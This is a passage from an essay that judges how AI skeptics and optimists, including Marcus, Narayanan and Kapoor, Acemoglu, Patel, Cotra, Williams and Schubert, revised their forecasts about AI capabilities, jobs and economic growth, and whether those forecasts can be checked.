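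Marcus also described his older position more modestly as time passed. In December 2024, he wrote that few skeptics would deny that AI had improved rapidly from 2020 to 2022, and that his point was that later gains were smaller. He cited the score of Google's Gemini 2 on the LiveBench benchmark, which was 35.1, against 34.3 for its predecessor. This is a fair account of his 2022 essay, which was about whether progress would continue, but not of his 2020 argument that more text would not supply what the models lacked.

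His main weakness is that he gave no dates, so we can't check whether his timeline moved. In that reply he said only that superintelligence would not arrive in the very near term, and after the Riemann proof he said only that AGI had not arrived. His financial warnings had no deadline either.

Skeptics can also make more specific economic claims, and these can fail as clearly as claims about ability. In the same reply, Marcus defended the technology writer Ed Zitron as someone else who stressed the industry's lack of profits. The programmer Dan Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checked Zitron's claims about the companies themselves. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that large technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow.

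Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30 percent higher than a year before. Google and Microsoft also grew quickly. Growth like this shows that Meta is not dying, though a narrower worry about costs might still be justified, because its operating profit rose by only 10 percent in that half-year. Luu adds that Zitron relied on an outside firm's estimates of Facebook's audience instead of Meta's own figures for users, revenue or profit.

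#### Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor published their diffusion argument in April 2025, before most of the results that contradicted other skeptics, and said then that it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. So they can't have invented it to explain away the Olympiad results or the Riemann proof. Their earlier work on products that didn't perform as advertised was mostly about predicting what individuals will do, which AI still hasn't done very well.

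Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their view of what AI can do. In 2025 they wrote that o3 could handle only tasks where errors have minor consequences. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues criticized the announcement, pointing out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google had also released neither the code nor the records of the run, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing software. But they accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

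They did not shorten their forecast. In a post from the same week, they wrote that their argument about jobs still depends on the speed of diffusion. Keeping the forecast is mostly consistent with their theory, because they never thought invention was the slowest stage. But they had also expected product development to be slow, since developers would need years to make agents reliable. If agents can now work for long periods without getting stuck, that stage should take less time than they thought, and they should have moved their forecast at least a little earlier.

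Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is hard to refute in the near future, but it can be partly tested against other people's forecasts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Narayanan and Kapoor think such rapid displacement is unlikely. They would clearly be wrong if it happened by 2030, but we would learn much less if it didn't, because a transition lasting 10 or 15 years would also leave most of those jobs in place in 2030.

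#### Acemoglu

Acemoglu's case reflects a change in who is making the argument. He didn't argue in 2020 that language models lacked the mechanisms needed for thought, so his low estimate can't be a retreat from that position. His estimate is also easier to test than most arguments on either side because it gives a number and a period. If AI raised productivity by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, his estimate would be too low by a factor of more than seven.

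Smaller errors would be harder to catch. If the true gain were 1.5 percent, his estimate would be less than half of that, but the gap would be less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Economists would struggle to find a gap that small in the official statistics.

The remaining question is whether he has raised the estimate. The most important input in his formula was the share of work that AI can affect. By October 2026 he had no doubt that current models were impressive, and someone who accepts that models can do much more than in 2023 should raise that share and therefore the estimate. His objection to the word "superintelligent" doesn't affect the calculation, since a "distorted" intelligence could still do a large share of office work. If he has kept the old figure, he needs a reason to think the newer abilities don't apply to many more tasks.

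#### Patel

Patel fails the first test, as he acknowledges. He added the requirement of continual learning only after working with models that had most of the abilities he once thought sufficient for knowledge work, which to an outsider would look like a retreat.

He passes the other tests more clearly than anyone else in the table. His claim that a worker must be able to learn on the job doesn't depend on whether models can reason. He gave specific dates, 2028 for AI to do a small business's taxes and 2032 for it to learn on the job. He lengthened his timelines because of his experience with the podcast, so his dates changed along with his reasons. Six months later he estimated between 2030 and 2035, which was consistent with his earlier estimate.

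A critic could still say that Patel will point to another missing ability in 2032. His forecasts have dates, so readers will be able to check whether he does. That would be a good reason to distrust him then, but anyone who revises a forecast after a failure could end up doing the same.

### Cotra's correction

Ajeya Cotra corrected a forecast quickly, although her mistake was to expect too little progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she revisited a forecast she had published less than two months earlier, on January 14. When she made it, the best model had a 50 percent time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

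In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra didn't take the figure literally. She relied more on the model's results on the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

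Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling about every 3.3 months. At the four-month doubling time that METR has measured since 2024, the horizon would reach only about 68 hours. So she was correcting for a higher starting point and also forecasting somewhat faster progress than the recent trend.

Cotra named an observation and a date, and moved her forecast as soon as the evidence changed. But the new figure may be impossible to check. She expected her colleagues to have trouble creating tasks long enough to measure such horizons, and in May METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Horizons may also become less meaningful. Cotra points out that most projects that take a team years are collections of shorter tasks, so agents that could dependably do 80 hours of work might handle much larger projects by dividing them up. She thinks this probably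 won't fully work, because someone still has to keep the whole project in mind.

Her correction is about what AI can do. We can't infer from it whether she has changed her mind about economic growth, and an economist who expects slow diffusion could accept every number in it.

### Williams on speed, scale and direction

In a November 2026 essay, Williams clearly states what a skeptic can still defend after these corrections. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims. The first is that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best people at almost every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

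Williams doubts all three but thinks that the people who believe them have the better record of predicting AI abilities. He cites the 2022 tournament and a scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author. The scenario covers the years up to 2026 and has held up surprisingly well. Williams also assumes that machines could in principle replicate everything in human thought.

One of Williams's general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so we should start with a low probability for the largest and fastest change in history. How much this matters depends on how low that probability is. Suppose the evidence so far is 20 times as likely if very fast change is coming as it would be otherwise. Someone who started at 1 percent should now be at 17 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent should be at 69 percent. Nobody can accuse Williams of inventing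 this argument after the older ones failed, because it was available in 2020 and in every earlier year. For the same reason, evidence from new models can outweigh the argument but can't refute it.

He concludes that skeptics have no decisive arguments, so they must allow that the people he fondly calls crazy might be right. He thinks governments should take that possibility seriously. In his view, the best skeptical arguments are about speed and scale. Recursive self-improvement may be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence more uneven and economic change more gradual, but the direction of change is the same.

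This concedes a lot about risk but much less about timelines. Long timelines are a claim about speed, so people who hold them can agree with Williams about direction and keep their forecasts. Even someone who expected AI to transform the economy by 2120 would agree about direction, but would disagree with Kokotajlo about almost every practical decision of the next ten years.

The essay also doesn't show that skeptics in general have changed their minds. Williams defines responsible skepticism partly by its acceptance of rapid progress, so the people he includes accept it by definition. As examples of claims that a responsible skeptic avoids, he links to Chomsky's 2023 essay and Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. His responsible skeptics include Cowen, who never based his forecast on missing abilities, as well as Erdil, Besiroglu and Narayanan. Pinker is a more interesting case, because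 he had earlier doubted that each new model would avoid the blunders of the one before. Newport would presumably reject the part about direction altogether.

### The optimists' economic predictions

People who expect fast change have made failed predictions too, mostly about the economy. In December 2024, Marcus said that optimists "never say they're sorry when their predictions are wrong". His example was Cruise, a driverless-car company that had just shut down its robotaxi business after spending $9 billion.

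In an online exchange from 2025, a skeptic and a programmer disagreed about which side had the better record. The skeptic granted that AI had done astonishingly well at games and narrow tests, but said that predictions of useful AI, such as driverless cars and robots that replace factory workers, had failed badly. The programmer had lost several bets against AI. He had bet, for example, that no AI would win a gold medal at an international programming contest before 2027, and lost 20 months before the deadline. He also found AI tools valuable at work.

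The skeptic asked for data instead of one person's experience. The programmer pointed to the growth in AI sales and suggested that both might be right, since AI could rapidly get better at software while other industries hardly changed. The skeptic answered that video games also earn a lot of money without automating anyone's job.

The skeptic was right to judge AI's useful work separately from its contest results, and that sales alone don't show higher productivity. But for optimists as well as skeptics, we have to distinguish people changing their minds from different people speaking. The executives who promised driverless cars in 2017 were mostly not the people who forecast the progress of language models, so we can infer little about Cotra's judgment from Cruise's failure. The skeptic's case has also weakened since then. The programmers whom AI slowed down in METR's first trial probably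 worked faster with it by the end of 2025, and agents have since become much better at freelance projects.

Marcus's charge is too sweeping, because some optimists do admit economic mistakes. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, a column for the conservative website Townhall, Bolt (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has admitted his predictions about jobs were wrong. Hinton had named a profession (radiologists) and a period (five years), so the prediction's failure was easy to see. Bolt takes this as a sign that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs, but one profession is not enough to establish that.

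Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs also predicts a specific outcome within a set period, which has more than three years left. The early signs don't favor him. In their May 2026 post, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American economy at the time, which said that growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. If those figures look much the same in 2030, Amodei will owe the same kind of explanation people now demand from Marcus.

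Investment is another way to test economic beliefs. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the political writer Yglesias (2026) says that Tyler Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias answers that they already have. Most of the financial advice they gave him was optimistic, such as buying shares in Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic that pays partly in stock, and following it would have made him money.

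This record counts in their favor, because they acted before most investors did on the belief that AI would become far more capable. But it is weak evidence about growth. Nvidia's shares can rise because companies are building data centers, whether or not the firms that use them become more productive. The bet between MacAskill's group and Moll is a better test, since it depends directly on output per person.

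The four tests also apply to optimists. Their central argument predates all of the failures. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that could design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". The argument also doesn't depend on optimists' predictions about offices and hospitals, because a few laboratories could automate their own research while most firms changed slowly. So optimists can be wrong about radiologists without giving up their argument about recursive self-improvement, much as economists can accept the Riemann proof without giving up their argument about weak links.

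People who expect human-level AI within a few decades have also changed their reasons. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), Stefan Schubert recalls that their case once looked like armchair speculation. Cotra's 2020 report compared the computing power used to train AI with estimates for the human brain, and its median date was around 2052. Schubert calls the report impressive but heavily dependent on theory, because changing its assumptions could move the result by decades. He prefers two newer kinds of evidence, the growth of time horizons and of AI companies' revenue, and thinks that people with very long timelines now have to explain why revenue growth would slow dramatically.

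This change of argument is fairly innocent, since revenue data hardly existed in 2020 and the forecasts changed along with the reasons. The weakness is the extrapolation. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. Another three years at that pace would take it to $9 trillion, and three more to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times current world output. Growth therefore has to slow at some point, but the trend can't show when. Schubert doesn't claim that it will continue forever, but he gives no date before which a slowdown would prove him wrong.

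One of his critics offered to bet that Anthropic's annualized revenue would still be below $200 billion on June 1, 2027. The trend would put it at roughly that level by then. Even $200 billion would be only 1 percent of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates the world pays for remote work.
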